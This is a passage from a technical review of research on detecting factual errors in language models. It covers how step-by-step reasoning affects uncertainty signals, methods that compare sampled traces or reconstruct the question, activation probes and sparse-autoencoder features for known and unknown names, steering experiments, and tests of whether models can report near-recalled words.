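The same mechanism affects the final answer. If the trace ends with "So it was 1847", the model will answer 1847 with probability close to 1, whether the year is right or wrong. Its uncertainty may have been visible when it first chose between the years, but the probability of the final answer reflects little of it.

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested how step-by-step reasoning affects methods for detecting wrong answers. On MMLU's multiple-choice questions, reasoning raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy from 81% to 92%, but the AUROC of its answer probabilities fell from 0.80 to 0.76. In a model of the same size trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, accuracy rose from 55% to 77% and AUROC fell from 0.72 to 0.64. Reasoning increased both models'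 confidence in their wrong answers as well as their right ones.

They then tried eight detection methods with three ways of prompting for reasoning, four models, four sets of open-ended tasks and two ways of grading the answers. AUROC fell in 440 of the 768 combinations, or 57%. If reasoning made no difference, AUROC would fall in about half of them by chance, so the overall effect is modest.

The results for factual recall are mixed. On TriviaQA and on PopQA, which includes many questions about obscure subjects, reasoning lowered the AUROC of perplexity, a measure of how improbable the model's words were under its own predictions, in 22 of 24 combinations when the researchers graded answers by matching text. When they graded by meaning, it fell in only 9 of 24. Whether reasoning seems to hide the signal therefore depends on how answers are graded. On the same datasets, two methods that compare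 several sampled answers got worse with reasoning in 26 and 29 of 48 combinations, about what one would expect by chance.

One example shows how reasoning can mislead a detector. When asked for Walter Matthau's first movie, a model gave a wrong answer and attributed it to sources such as IMDb and Wikipedia, although it had not looked anything up. Its stated certainty rose from 0.2 to 1.0. The correct answer, *The Kentuckian*, appeared in 3 of 15 further samples in one test and 1 of 20 in another, so the model had probably stored the fact but usually failed to recall it.

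#### A larger loss in models that read images

*When Thinking Hurts* (Singal, 2026) found a much larger loss in a model that answers questions about images. The POPE test asks whether an object appears in a photograph. Singal scored only the "yes" answers because the model tended to be more confident when it answered yes, whether or not it was right. The table gives the AUROC of the average entropy over the answer and over the trace.

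| Model | Answer entropy | Trace entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B without reasoning | 0.899 | No trace |
| Qwen3-VL-8B with reasoning | 0.492 | 0.647 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B with reasoning | 0.716 | 0.759 |
| InternVL3-8B, only when it reasoned | 0.602 | 0.608 |

With reasoning, Qwen's answer entropy was no better than chance. The trace contained some of the missing information, but far less than the model's answers had without reasoning. Singal reports an AUROC of 0.786 for trace entropy, but this combines POPE with a harder test, HallusionBench, where the trace was more informative. On POPE, the length of Qwen's trace had an AUROC of 0.710, which was better than trace entropy.

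GLM's answer entropy remained useful, so the loss depends on the model and probably on how its developers trained it. The error counts were also small. Qwen gave only 34 wrong "yes" answers with reasoning and 51 without. These models had to recognize objects rather than recall facts.

A small follow-up test, closer to open-ended recall, used 97 questions about images with free-form answers. Qwen's answer entropy had an AUROC of 0.467, while its trace entropy had an AUROC of 0.733. When a model reasons before answering, its trace may therefore be a better indicator of uncertainty than its answer. However, Qwen always chose the most probable token, and random sampling might preserve more uncertainty in the answer.

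### Agreement across several traces

A system can generate several traces and compare them instead of searching one for uncertainty. Wang and colleagues' RACE takes the model's main answer and five more samples, then adds up four scores: how much the answers vary, how often the short versions of the traces contradict one another, how well the main trace predicts the sampled answers, and the share of entities the short version leaves out.

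Comparing the traces can reveal problems that don't show in the answers. In one example, a model is asked which city a company founded by Robert Smith has its headquarters in. Three of four responses give New York, but one trace mentions Procter & Gamble and then a company called "Smith & Nance", another the advertising agency Ogilvy, and a third Smith Barney. The model seems to have guessed a likely city for several different companies.

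In Wang and colleagues' tests of seven reasoning models, RACE had an AUROC of 0.81–0.91 on TriviaQA and 0.72–0.79 on NQ-Open, a version of Natural Questions. SINdex, which compares only the answers, scored 0.77–0.89 on TriviaQA and 0.65–0.73 on NQ-Open. Comparing traces therefore helps on factual questions, but most of the signal is already in the answers. Comparing raw traces worked poorly, with an AUROC of 0.52–0.70 on TriviaQA, because so much of their text doesn't bear on the answer.

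The AUROCs are calculated across different questions, so they partly reflect question difficulty. RACE also failed Zollicoffer and colleagues' test on science questions, which suggests that it depends heavily on the final answers.

In a test on 100 questions, RACE took about 49% longer than generating a single response, mostly because of the extra samples. That figure understates the added computation because the samples ran in parallel. With five extra responses, the model generates roughly six times as much text, and RACE also needs an 8-billion-parameter model to shorten the traces. RACE requires all the traces to be complete, so it can help a system withhold an answer but can't provide a warning while the first trace is in progress.

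Agreement works best when the model sometimes recalls the right answer, as in the Walter Matthau example. If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, its agreement will look like knowledge. Yet in Thoria and colleagues' tests on GPQA-Diamond, agreement among 15 responses predicted failure much better than uncertainty within one trace (about 0.78 against 0.42 on their precision-recall measure). This was true even for the one model whose failures they had classified as committed, the kind for which they had expected agreement to be a poor signal. Using both signals raised the score by 0.026–0.045, but with only 198 questions the gain could be due to chance.

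### Drift from the question

A model can also go wrong by answering a different question from the one it received. In *Answering the Wrong Question*, Gourabathina, Padhi and colleagues (2026) look for this error with a method called Trace Inversion. After the model writes its trace, they show it only that trace and ask it to reconstruct the question. Three programs then compare the reconstruction with the original: one compares their meanings numerically, one uses a language model to judge whether they match, and one checks whether the original supports the reconstruction. If at least two find a mismatch, the system declines to answer.

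One question describes a grandson and a grandfather trying to book a ride and asks who was uncomfortable using the phone. The text doesn't contain the answer. The reconstructed question asked who was *more likely* to be uncomfortable, which shows that the model had replaced a question about a fact with one about a stereotype.

Gourabathina and colleagues tested four models on nine sets of questions, including exam questions, mathematics and reading comprehension. They measured how often the system correctly answered or declined, counting it as correct to answer when the model would be right and to decline when it would be wrong. Trace Inversion beat five other methods in 33 of 36 comparisons. Its three losses were all on sets that test knowledge, one on MMLU and two on Knowledge Crosswords, where a model fills in missing names from facts that connect them.

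One would expect Trace Inversion to struggle when a model understands the question but recalls the wrong fact. Suppose a model is asked what year a botanist described a moss, and it recalls 1847 instead of 1843. Its trace is still about that question, so the reconstructed question will match the original and the system will release the wrong answer. The method could catch a failed recall if the model drifted to a more familiar moss. It also requires a finished trace and three prompts to a language model for each question.

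## Warning signs in internal activations

A reasoning trace that gives the year as 1847 instead of 1843 may contain no hedging, no mention of another year and no drift from the question. The model's activations could still differ from those that produce a correct answer. Researchers look for this difference by training a correctness probe, which uses the activations to estimate how likely the answer is to be wrong.

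### How to build a correctness probe

Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, follow a common recipe:

1. They have a model solve 100 problems from MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, and save the traces.
2. For each trace, they record the activations at one layer and one token. The result is a long list of numbers, **h**.
3. They label the trace 1 if its final answer is wrong and 0 if it is right.
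4. They fit a logistic classifier that predicts the label from **h**.
5. They repeat this for other layers, keep the layer that predicts best in cross-validation, and test the probe on 200 new problems.

The classifier has one weight for each number in **h**:

p(error) = σ(**w** · **h** + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose **h** had only two numbers, 2 and −1, with weights 0.5 and 0.25 and b = −0.25. The weighted sum plus b is 1 − 0.25 − 0.25 = 0.5, which σ converts to an error probability of 0.62. Fitting the probe means choosing the weights that make the observed labels most probable. With so many weights and only 100 problems, the probe could memorize its training traces, so Yuan and colleagues add a penalty for large weights.

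The test problems have to be new for the same reason. Kirin reports that an earlier paper on the looped model overstated its results partly because material from the same source item appeared in both the training and test sets.

The token a probe reads determines how early it can give a warning. Yuan and colleagues' highest AUROC on new problems, about 0.95 for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, comes from the last token of the complete trace. The model has finished reasoning by then, so the probe is checking the result. To give a warning, a probe has to work at the end of the question or early in the trace.

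### What a name reveals before the trace

In *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, Gottesman and Geva (2024) used a probe to predict what share of questions about a person, place or work a model would answer correctly, based on its activations when it had read only the name. They gave models a phrase such as "This document describes Napoleon" and took the activations at the last token of the name, from three layers about three-quarters of the way through the network.

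The test covered 3,472 subjects with about five questions each. On subjects the probe had not seen, its predictions correlated with the models' accuracy at 0.58–0.68. The number of views of a subject's Wikipedia page correlated with accuracy at only 0.25–0.32, so the probe was detecting more than how well known a subject was. A probe trained on these questions also predicted how accurate the models' biographies would be, with a correlation of about 0.6.

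But the probe estimates the model's average accuracy across questions about a subject. One model answered 67% of 12 questions about George Washington correctly, and a perfect estimate of 67% wouldn't show whether the model would miss his birthplace or his father's name. For the moss question, such a probe might show that the model knows little about the botanist, but not whether it will recall the year.

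#### Features for known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked inside the activations for whatever distinguishes known names from unknown ones. They asked Google's Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They scored each feature by

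separation = share of unknown names that activate it − share of known names that activate it

A feature that is active on 90% of unknown names and 5% of known ones would score 0.85. The best features worked for all four kinds of name and were in the middle layers. One was active on "Wilson Brown", an invented player, and "Turquoise Submarine", an invented Beatles song. Both words in that title are familiar, so the feature seems to respond to the whole name. Ferrando and colleagues found similar features in Llama 3.1 8B.

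These features also affect whether the model answers. When the researchers amplified the unknown-name feature, the 2-billion-parameter chat model declined nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names, as well as a question about a famous player. When they amplified the known-name feature, it made up an answer about Wilson Brown. These changes were large, about twice the size of the activations themselves, and their effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama.

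In another test, researchers looked for internal features that predicted errors just before the model began its answer. The best feature in a 2-billion-parameter Gemma chat model had an AUROC of 0.73 on questions the model did not decline to answer. In ordinary text, the same feature is active on statements that something is unknown or undisclosed, such as a report that the cause of a fire is still under investigation. Because the AUROC was calculated across different questions, it may partly reflect how obscure the names in them were.

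#### A familiar name with a missing fact

Anthropic researchers described a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku in the Transformer Circuits Thread in 2025. Features that lead the model to reply that it can't answer are active by default when a user asks a question, and features for known names and known answers suppress them. The model answers "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but replies that it can't find a record of Michael Batkin, an unknown name. When the researchers activated the known-answer features for Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport.

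The mechanism can fail when the name is familiar but the fact is missing. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. Several of the known-name and known-answer features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly, the model declined to answer. Without any intervention, it also declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher.

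The Karpathy error resembles the effect of cue familiarity in people, which strengthens the feeling of knowing without improving recall. Activating the known-answer features makes the model more likely to answer but doesn't supply the fact. The parallel isn't exact, since Ferrando and colleagues classed a name as known based on the facts the model could produce about it, whereas a cue can seem familiar to a person just because they saw it recently.

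The researchers identified only part of the mechanism. They had to change the features far beyond their normal range to get clear effects, and activating the unknown-name features did not make the model decline to answer the question about Jordan.

#### Invented names

In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) invented more than 62,000 terms and names by recombining parts of real ones, such as "Battle for Wagner" and "Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival". They kept only those that never appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. They then asked models whether each thing existed, what it was, and when and where it originated or took place.

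The table shows how often two reasoning models treated invented events, works and places as real. DeepSeek-R1 32B is a smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output.

| Model | Does it exist? | What is it? | When? | Where? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, low effort | 5% | 62% | 56% | 80% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium effort | 4% | 58% | 38% | 68% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 15% | 67% | 48% | 64% |

When asked directly, GPT-OSS-20B denied that about 95% of the invented names existed, but at low effort it gave a place for 80% of them. So a model can have information that a name is unfamiliar and still answer a question that assumes the name is real. People made a similar mistake with Schunn and colleagues' switched arithmetic problems. Jung and Gonen did not examine activations, so their results don't show whether known-name features were active.

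Reasoning models do not always invent more details than other models. Gemma 3 12B, which is not one of the benchmark's reasoning models, invented a meaning, date or place for 77–86% of the same names. GPT-OSS-20B made up less at medium reasoning effort than at low effort, but the figures include only traces that reached an answer, and at medium effort the model often ran out of tokens first. Some of the hardest names may therefore be missing from the medium-effort figure.

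Models declined to answer at similar rates for invented names and rare real ones, with a correlation of 0.78 across 64 combinations of model, question type and set of names. The correlation between invented and common names was 0.31. A model's responses to invented names may therefore indicate how it handles rare topics. However, invented names only test encoding failures, because the model has no stored fact about them that it could fail to recall.

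### Probes on factual questions without a trace

In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) trained probes on a task much closer to the moss question. Seven small models answered 500 TriviaQA questions without a reasoning trace. The probes read the activations after the question but before the first answer token, and again at each of the next four tokens.

The comparison was clearest for the five models with at least 410 million parameters. Their best probes had AUROCs of 0.66–0.73, though some may have used activations from after the answer had begun. A simple measure of the probability the model assigned to its own answer did better, at 0.71–0.76. With activations from before the first answer token, the probe's AUROC was only 0.63 for Qwen2.5-7B, the most accurate model, and 0.66 for Pythia-1.4B.

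The entropy of a model's probabilities for its first answer token can be computed before the answer begins, and *On the Tip of the Tongue* found that it also predicts errors. This weakens Roy and colleagues' argument that probes are still useful because methods based on output probabilities can't give a warning that early. A probe would have to predict errors better than first-token entropy to justify the extra work, and Roy and colleagues did not compare the two.

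They also report that the signal was strongest before the answer in some of the larger models, but this evidence is weak. They say one of their seven results would survive a Holm-Bonferroni correction for multiple tests, but that would require a p-value of about 0.007 or less, and their lowest is 0.012.

#### When reasoning changes the outcome

Reasoning before answering can also make a warning based on direct recall inaccurate, because it can change whether the model's answer is right. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (2026) compares answers to TriviaQA questions with and without thinking. For the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, thinking corrected a wrong answer on 12.3% of questions and made a right answer wrong on 5.4%. The model was right both ways on 19.3% and wrong both ways on 63.0%.

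A probe that perfectly predicted whether the direct answer would be right would flag 92% of the answers that were wrong after thinking, but also 39% of those that were right. Its AUROC for the final answers would be only about 0.77. A probe trained on the outcomes after thinking could do better if the activations at the end of the question also indicated which wrong direct answers the trace would correct.

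Longer reasoning may make that information harder to read. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) tests probes on activations taken after the question but before the model generates anything. For GPT-OSS-20B at high reasoning effort, a linear probe predicted whether the majority of five answers would be right with an AUROC of 0.64, while a small neural network reached 0.76. When the probes instead predicted the model's success rate on each question, the neural network lost more accuracy than the linear probe at high effort. So a more complex probe does not reliably recover the signal.

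### What activations add to the text

Yuan and colleagues also read the activations at the first step of the trace. On mathematics problems, their probe for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model had an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.59 for a classifier that used word frequencies in the same step. They call the difference of 0.20 a concealment gap because the activations contained information about errors that the classifier did not find in the text. That information could not have come from hedging, since at most 1% of the traces contained any.

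The gap is evidence of an early signal, but its size is uncertain because the 95% interval for the probe's 0.79 runs from 0.63 to 0.84. Word frequencies are also a weak test of what the text reveals, because they ignore word order and most of the meaning. For example, "1843, not 1847" and "1847, not 1843" have identical word frequencies.

On Kirin's logic puzzles, the probe's advantage over text classifiers depended on which classifier Kirin used. A classifier based on word frequencies had an AUROC of 0.64 on the prompt and the first 48 tokens, well below the probe's 0.76. DeBERTa, a language model that Kirin fine-tuned on the same text, reached 0.77. Another fine-tuned model reached only 0.55, and DeBERTa fell to 0.52 when Kirin labeled each trace by the first answer it stated instead of the last. A weak text classifier can make a signal look more hidden than it is, though these results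 don't establish that the text contains everything the probe uses.

Yuan and colleagues tested only one reasoning model, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. At the first step of its traces, the probe's AUROC was 0.69. These results don't show that the model was still undecided at that point, or that the same method would work for factual recall.

### Testing the difficulty objection

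A probe may predict errors by detecting hard questions. Kirin's second set of puzzles partly supports this explanation, since the early activations added little once the baseline included difficulty. Yet when given a right and a wrong answer to the same question, the probe ranked them correctly in 74% of pairs.

Kirin also tested whether adding the trace's first 48 tokens improved on the activations at the end of the question alone. It raised AUROC by 0.049 (interval 0.008 to 0.089), so some of the signal seems to arise after the model starts writing. But the within-question result did not clearly carry over to a related version of the model, whose probe ranked 57% of pairs correctly, with an interval that included chance.

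The text-based classifier, which used only word frequencies, ranked 75% of the same pairs correctly, about as well as the probe. This weakens the case for activations here as well, because a program could distinguish right from wrong attempts without access to the model's internals.

To control for problem difficulty, Yuan and colleagues sampled five traces for each of 50 mathematics problems and compared right and wrong attempts at the same problem. In three ordinary chat models, the probe's error scores were 0.55–0.69 standard deviations higher for wrong traces than for right ones. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, that corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.65–0.69. In a fourth model, the difference was 0.13 standard deviations, or an AUROC of about 0.54.

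These figures are far below the 0.95 for complete traces from different problems, as expected if much of that result came from problem difficulty. The reasoning model did not pass the test. Only 14 problems had both right and wrong traces, and the difference was slightly in the wrong direction but indistinguishable from zero. The strongest evidence for a signal beyond difficulty therefore comes from chat models solving mathematics problems and one small looped model solving puzzles.

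### Whether changing the signal repairs the answer

If the activations that predict an error also cause it, changing them might produce a right answer. Yuan and colleagues tried four ways of using the probe or the activations to improve mathematics answers:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Push activations away from the error direction | Accuracy rose by at most 4 points and sometimes fell |
| Pick the trace with the lowest error score out of 12 | 62% right in the 3B model, against 56% for a random pick and 75% for a majority vote |
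| Ask the model to try again | Accuracy fell by 3 points |
| Replace activations in a wrong trace with those from a right one | Accuracy fell from 65% to 35% in the 3B model and stayed at 33% in the 7B model |

In the 3-billion-parameter model, at least one of the 12 traces was right for 88% of problems, so a good probe could usually have picked a right answer. The probe achieved only about a fifth of the possible gain over a random pick. In the 7-billion-parameter model, it did slightly worse than a random pick. This is another test of the difficulty objection, because the probe had to choose among answers to the same problem.

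Yuan and colleagues conclude that the signal is diagnostic and not causal. Their experiments support only the narrower conclusion that these particular changes to the activations did not reliably repair reasoning. Activations copied from another trace may not fit the text around them, and blending the original and copied activations equally reduced the smaller model's accuracy to zero. Subtracting the error direction raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 33% to 47%, which is evidence against their conclusion, but the percentages are consistent with only 15 test cases, where the gain would be two more right answers.

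Roy and colleagues tried something similar on factual questions. They pushed the activations along the probe's direction just before the answer, at six strengths in each of seven models, and no wrong answer became right. They changed only one layer at one token, so they can't rule out that a broader change would work. *ChainSearch* (2026), which studies probes and steering on a synthetic reasoning task, also notes that the direction a probe finds may not be the best one for changing the model's behavior.

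Steering a model along a direction shared by wrong answers about mosses, films and kings is unlikely to correct a failed recall, because the direction contains no information about which year is right. At most, it could change how the model retrieves facts or whether it answers. Ferrando and colleagues changed whether the model answered, which doesn't require supplying the missing fact.

A signal can help a model decide when to abstain even if it doesn't cause errors. When Kirin used a probe to choose which 70% of answers to keep, accuracy on those answers rose by 4.2 points. But when several sampled answers to the same question were available, adding the early probe gave no measurable improvement over using their agreement alone.

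### Finding where a trace goes wrong

A probe that predicts a wrong answer does not show whether the model could have reached the right one. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, using two Qwen3 reasoning models (4 and 8 billion parameters) on hard mathematics problems. They cut each wrong trace at various steps and had the model continue from each cut, usually eight or sixteen times. They estimated how recoverable the trace still was from the share of continuations that reached the right answer.

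They count a trace as lost from the first step after which that share never again rises above 10%. This gives three kinds of failure, which have rough counterparts in recall:

| Failure in mathematics | Nearest case in recall | Missed by the probe (8B model) |
|---|---|---|
| The right answer is out of reach from the start | The fact was never stored, or the model can't recall it even with reasoning | About 80% |
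| One step puts the right answer out of reach | The trace leads the model away from a fact it could have recalled | 81% |
| The right answer stays within reach | Another attempt would recall the fact | 47% |

The probe missed a wrong trace if, after the final step, it still estimated at least a 50% chance that the answer was right. A higher cutoff would catch more errors but also raise more false alarms. The pattern is still discouraging for early warning, because the probe was best at catching failures that another attempt might have fixed anyway.

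The ranking depends on how the researchers train the probe. When they trained another probe on the same activations using the continuation results, it tended to rank the last two kinds of failure in the opposite order. So a probe's error score does not directly show why the model failed.

The activations also added little information beyond the text. The main probe predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.81 in both models. A classifier using eleven features of the text, such as how often the model checked its work or backtracked, reached 0.78 in one model and 0.77 in the other. The probe's advantage was statistically clear but below the 0.05 minimum that Subhnil and colleagues had set in advance for showing that the probe used information in the activations.

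Finding the step at which the trace was lost was harder. This step tended to come about 70–75% of the way through, so a simple rule could guess its position from the trace's length. In the smaller model, a probe trained to find the step did not beat this rule in any of the ten runs. Averaging several probes beat it in one version of the test, so the activations may contain some information about the step. The labels were also noisy because they depended on a small number of continuations.

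The method would need changes to work on factual recall. Each step was at least 400 tokens long, far longer than GPT-OSS-20B's average trace on SimpleQA, so a whole failed recall would usually fit inside one step.

### Recall during a reasoning trace

Results from mathematics and logic can't establish what a probe would find when a model reasons about a fact. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) describes earlier work in which probes of the activations right after the question predicted success better than chance on trivia, but the signal was harder to read in mathematical reasoning. It also describes *Inside-Out*, a study in which a model could rank the right answer highest internally and still consistently fail to produce it. A probe that detected such cases would resemble the monitor in Hart's direct-access account much more than a feature that responds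 to a familiar name does.

The signal may also change when a trace mixes recall with reasoning. *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (2026) studies a pattern in how activations change as a model generates text. In one model, turning on thinking for GPQA-Diamond's science questions raised accuracy but brought the pattern back to the base model's level. The paper suggests that recalling specialist knowledge dilutes the signal. If so, it would be risky to train a probe on mathematics and use it on factual questions.

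A trace can even cause a model to get a fact wrong that it otherwise recalls correctly. *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (2026) reports that in nearly 70% of the cases where reasoning models stated something false during a trace, they got the same fact right without the preceding text. A probe on the question alone could not directly detect such an error, because the text that caused it had not yet been generated.

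Reading the activations throughout the trace could help with this. *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes a single false step from a trace that has gone wrong as a whole, and estimates both as the model writes. In a trace about the moss, mentioning 1843 would be a false step if the right year were 1847, but the trace could still recover if the model later recalled the book. An alarm at every false step would interrupt some traces that would have recovered.

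The missing experiment would compare correct and incorrect traces for the same question, using facts the model has stored. WikiProfile's questions would suit it because the completion test can separate recall failures from encoding failures. Researchers could sample many traces per question, keep the questions the model answers correctly only some of the time, and force an answer at each sentence to find where the model commits to an answer. They would then train a probe only on activations before that point and compare it with first-token entropy and a strong reader of the same text. To test transfer, they could apply the probe unchanged to SimpleQA. Short traces would leave few tokens for the probe to use, and facts the model always misses would need a separate test.

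## Asking the model whether it will be able to recall

Asking the model whether it knows when the botanist described the moss doesn't require its activations or a set of graded answers, both of which a researcher needs to build a probe. Psychologists ask people the same kind of question, so these judgments also allow the most direct comparison between models and people.

### Three ways to ask

| Method | Example | What counts as the judgment | Needs an answer first? |
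|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | "From 0 to 100, how confident are you that you know the year?" | The number the model writes | No |
| Yes/no question | "Can you answer this question correctly?" | The probability of "yes" as the next token | No |
| Judging an answer | "Proposed answer: 1847. Is this true?" | The probability of "true" as the next token | Yes |

For the yes/no question, researchers usually compute

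J = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

If "yes" has a probability of 0.6 and "no" has 0.2, J is 0.75. A model may write "yes" to two questions while J is 0.95 for one and 0.55 for the other, so J can rank questions that get the same written answer.

Having a model judge its own answers goes back to Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They sampled answers to trivia, arithmetic, mathematics word problems, programming and story completion tasks from models of up to 52 billion parameters, then measured P(True), the probability the model gave to each answer being true. P(True) separated right answers from wrong ones, and did so better in larger models, although the models tended to rate their own answers too highly. The models judged an answer better when they first saw several of their other answers to the same question. If those answers disagree,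 for example by giving 1843, 1847 and 1851 for the same date, the model has more reason to doubt any one of them.

Kadavath and colleagues also tested a method that needs no proposed answer. They added an output to the model and trained it to predict, from the last token of the question, how often the model's sampled answers would be right. If 12 of 30 answers are right, the correct value is 0.4. They called this prediction P(IK), for "I know", though it is closer to a probe than to a reply. After training on trivia alone, the added output could partly distinguish the mathematics, programming and story questions that the model could answer from those it could not, but its probabilities on these questions were poorly calibrated.

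P(IK) might reflect how hard questions are in general rather than whether this model can answer them. To check, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of similar ability with different training data. The predictions were slightly better for a model's own answers than for the other model's, so general difficulty does not fully explain them.

Ratings that the model writes out are easier to collect because they need no access to probabilities, but they are coarse. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on models' self-monitoring, cites a study by Dai in which more than 75% of ratings on a 0–100 scale fell on just three values. A 0–20 scale gave more informative ratings. The survey also cites work by Huff and Ulakçı in which GPT models largely failed to predict their own later performance on a memory test, a prediction people routinely make when deciding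 what to study.

### The human procedure, applied to models

The closest copy of Hart's recall, judgment and recognition procedure is in *Knowing Without Naming*. As in Brown and McNeill's experiment, the model gets a definition and has to name the word. The researchers collected 1,503 English and 903 Chinese definitions, removed proper names, and paraphrased the rest so that a model could not simply continue a dictionary entry. They tested four Qwen2.5 models and two Llama 3.1 models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, on four tasks:

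1. Before trying to name the word, the model gives its confidence, on a scale of 0 to 100, that it would recognize the word among four options. It also answers a yes/no version of the question.
2. It tries to name the word 21 times. Only a word it misses every time counts as a failure.
3. It picks the word from four options, shown in four different orders. At least three correct choices count as recognition.
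4. For each failure, it gets the word's first letter, or first character in Chinese, and tries again.

The models failed to name 15–29% of the English words and 57–72% of the Chinese ones. Among the failures with a clear recognition result, the ratio of recognized to unrecognized words was 11.2 to 1 in English and 4.9 to 1 in Chinese.

Recognition is weak evidence that a model had stored the word, because the model can often work out which option fits the definition. When the researchers replaced the right option with another word that fit the definition, the models consistently chose the replacement in 28–41% of cases. The first-letter test was meant to be stronger evidence, since the model has to produce the word itself.

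In one case, the largest Qwen model had to name the belief that countries should manage their international relations independently. It answered "isolationism" 21 times, yet picked the correct answer, "unilateralism", in all four orders of the recognition test. It gave the correct answer in 20 of 20 tries when told that the word begins with "u", but in none of 20 without a hint and none of 20 when given a wrong letter.

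| After 21 failures | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Twenty more tries without a hint | 11.2% | 4.5% |
| Correct first letter or character | 61.6% | 34.3% |
| Wrong first letter or character | 4.8% | 1.3% |

The percentages are the share of words the model named at least once. Before rounding, that share was 50.3 points higher in English and 29.8 points higher in Chinese with the correct letter as a hint than with further tries. The gain was just as large for the English words that human annotators confirmed as the only good answer, so the letter was not merely helping the model choose among synonyms.

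As with the first-token hints in earlier experiments, the letter might help the model search for a word that fits, rather than finish recalling one it had partly recalled. A comparison in English is evidence against this. The researchers hinted at a wrong word that fit the definition about as well as the right one, and the models produced the right word 28.9 points more often than the wrong one. But that figure comes from 44 definitions, with an interval from 8 to 48 points, and there was no such difference in Chinese. *Before the Word* (Cárdenas Piepereit, 2026) found information about an object's name in three small models' activations after they read a description of the object, but results were mixed on whether that information was weaker when naming failed.

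Step-by-step reasoning also helped models recall some words. With five tries each, it scored 31.1 points higher than plain retries in English, but only 5.8 points higher in Chinese. A model that reasoned first would therefore have recalled many of the words it failed to name directly.

The letter barely helped on a set of 300 capitals, chemical elements and multiplication problems. It fixed 2.0% of the recognized failures, against 1.3% with a wrong letter. This result may not carry over to the moss question, because the failures could have been mostly arithmetic. Of the 300 items, 90 were multiplication problems, which a model has to calculate rather than recall, and each model missed about 100 items. First-token hints did fix many errors on ordinary trivia.

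### What the models reported

The researchers then tested whether models could report which words they had nearly recalled. A model could give the word, reply "TOT" if it felt that it knew the word but couldn't recall it, or reply "DK" if it didn't know it.

The model gets this question right after being told its answer is wrong, because in a new conversation it may be responding to a different word. One model, asked for the first letter of a word defined in the prompt, guessed "E", apparently for "escapade", although it could correctly name the word as "adventure". Brown and McNeill guarded against the same confusion by checking which word a person had been trying to recall.

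If the reports were informative, the model would reply "TOT" more often for words it went on to recognize. The researchers divided the odds of a "TOT" reply for recognized words by the odds for unrecognized ones. This odds ratio was 1.06, with an interval from 0.75 to 1.50, where 1 means no difference. A weak relationship is still possible, partly because each English model had only 18 to 41 unrecognized words.

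How often a model replied "TOT" depended mostly on the model. In a wider test of fourteen models on the English words, Gemma 3 27B gave this reply 4 times and Mistral 7B gave it 1,468 times, although the numbers of words they failed to name but recognized differed by less than a factor of two. The way of asking also mattered. The larger Llama model replied "TOT" only 10 times in new conversations, but after its answers had been rejected, it did so for 78% of the English words it had failed to name but recognized.

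### Spoken and computed signals

Telling failure from success is an easier task than telling one kind of failure from another. For four of the models, the researchers compared several signals on the same words:

| Signal | What it requires | AUROC for failed naming |
|---|---|---|
| Rating from 0 to 100 | One short reply | 0.50–0.59 |
| Probability of "yes" | The question only | 0.52–0.70 |
| Probe on activations | The question only, after training | 0.58–0.72 |
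| P(True) | One answer | 0.72–0.84 |
| Entropy of sampled answers | Twenty answers | 0.73–0.81 |
| Features of the right word, such as frequency | The right word | 0.60–0.75 |
| Failures of the other five models | Their graded answers | 0.86–0.93 |

The figures for the rating come from a prompt that told the model to use the whole scale. Without that instruction, the rating was no better than chance. Even with it, each model used only 3 to 19 different numbers, whereas P(True) took hundreds of values.

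The prompt asked the model whether it could *recognize* the word, but the table scores the rating on whether the model could *name* it, which makes the comparison a little unfair to the rating. Since the model recognized most of the words it failed to name, a high rating before a failure was often justified. But the yes/no question also asked about recognition, and its probabilities did better. The rating also failed to distinguish recognized failures from unrecognized ones, with an AUROC of 0.48–0.56. The number the model wrote therefore seems to have left out some information that was present in its probabilities.

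P(True) and the entropy of sampled answers did best, but both require the model to answer at least once, so they can't give a warning before the first answer. The signals available from the question alone were much weaker.

The last row of the table suggests that much of the probe's success came from detecting difficult words. If five other models miss a word, the sixth will probably miss it too, and that prediction uses no information about the sixth model's own state. This method can't warn of a failure on a new question, because someone has to know the right answer to grade the other models. The study did not test whether disagreement among the models alone would work as well.

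None of the six main models was a reasoning model, so these results describe judgments about direct naming. The wider test included one reasoning model, a 14-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. It failed to name 11.6% of the English words, compared with 24.7% for the Qwen2.5 model of the same size, but its "TOT" replies were no more informative. The study also had no human group, so it is unknown how people would do on these definitions, many of which the researchers chose because the words are rare.

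### Judgments after a model learns new facts

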